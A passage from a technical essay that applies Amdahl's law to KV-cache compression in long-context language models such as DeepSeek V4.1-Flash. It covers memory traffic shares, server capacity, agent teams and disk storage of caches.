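| First cut | 13.3 | 20 | 33.3 | 40% | 3.0-fold |
| Second cut | 2.2 | 20 | 22.2 | 10% | 1.5-fold |
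| Third cut | 0.4 | 20 | 20.4 | 2% | 1.09-fold |

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. All three cuts are the same size as a ratio, but the first saves 67 units of cost and the third saves fewer than 2. If the cache accounts for 10% of the cost, even eliminating it would make the service only 1.11 times cheaper. A laboratory would have little reason to work on a fourth cut. That alone could stall progress, and the stall would look much like fishing out in a record of savings.

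Measurements on other models show how much the rest of the system affects the speedup. Wang and Wang (2026), in *HieraSparse*, found that attention can take more than 60% of the time per token at long contexts in a model with ordinary GQA. At a 60% share, eliminating attention time would make decoding 2.5 times as fast. In Hwang's tests at 512,000 tokens, reading only 2,048 of them cut the time per step by a factor of 1.8, from 18.0 to 10.1 milliseconds. Song, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding*, also limited reading to 2,048 tokens, in contexts of 128,000. Output increased by a factor of up to 1.51 for one model, 1.88 for another and 6.43 for a third.

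For V4.1-Flash, the cache now accounts for a small share of memory traffic in many situations. A server with eight Rubin GPUs has 2,304 gigabytes of GPU memory. At one byte per parameter, the model's main weights take up 552 gigabytes, and its separate lookup table can stay in host memory. That leaves 1,752 gigabytes for caches, enough for about 1,870 conversations of a million tokens each. The same space would hold four such conversations with the cache of DeepSeek's 67B model.

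| Users at once | Tokens each | Cache stored | Cache read per step | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 24 GB | 8 GB | 1% |
| 256 | 1 million | 240 GB | 49 GB | 8% |
| 1,870 | 1 million | 1,750 GB | 357 GB | 39% |

With 256 users, cutting the cache traffic to a quarter would reduce the total by 1% at 100,000 tokens and by 6% at a million. The server also has enough memory for a larger batch without further compression. There is little to save in computation either, since decoding requires only a quarter more of it at a million tokens than at 4,000.

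### How the cache could become the bottleneck again

These shares depend on how people use the model. If contexts grew to 10 million tokens, the caches of 256 users would need about 2,400 gigabytes and no longer fit on the server. Reading them would account for 45% of the traffic. In the cost example, a context 36 times as long would undo the first two cuts and bring the cache back to 80% of the total. V4.1-Flash supports only a million tokens, but context lengths have grown quickly before, and a smaller cache makes longer contexts easier to serve.

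Software agents that work in parallel also need more caches. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an experimental mode in which a lead agent creates teammates that start with either an empty context or a copy of the lead agent's context. On 172 programming tasks with an eight-hour limit, teams nearly or fully solved 30% and single agents 20%. These results are preliminary and compare the best configurations of each kind, but they suggest that demand for such teams could grow.

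The cache's share of the cost rises when agents wait. An agent that spends ten minutes running a test suite does no arithmetic on the GPU, but its cache still takes up GPU memory unless the operator moves it. Adding more agents doesn't automatically raise the share, because each one also needs arithmetic for the tokens it writes.

The same proportional saving matters more on disk, where the cache doesn't compete with model weights and arithmetic for space. DeepSeek keeps long-range entries for at least 72 hours. In that time, a service that processed a trillion new tokens a day would accumulate 2.7 petabytes with V4.1-Flash, compared with 211 petabytes at V3's cache size. Halving the cache again would halve the storage needed, or let the operator keep conversations for six days instead of three. It would also halve the data the servers load whenever someone resumes a conversation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*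 describes storage and data movement as growing bottlenecks now that sparse attention has reduced the computation for long texts.
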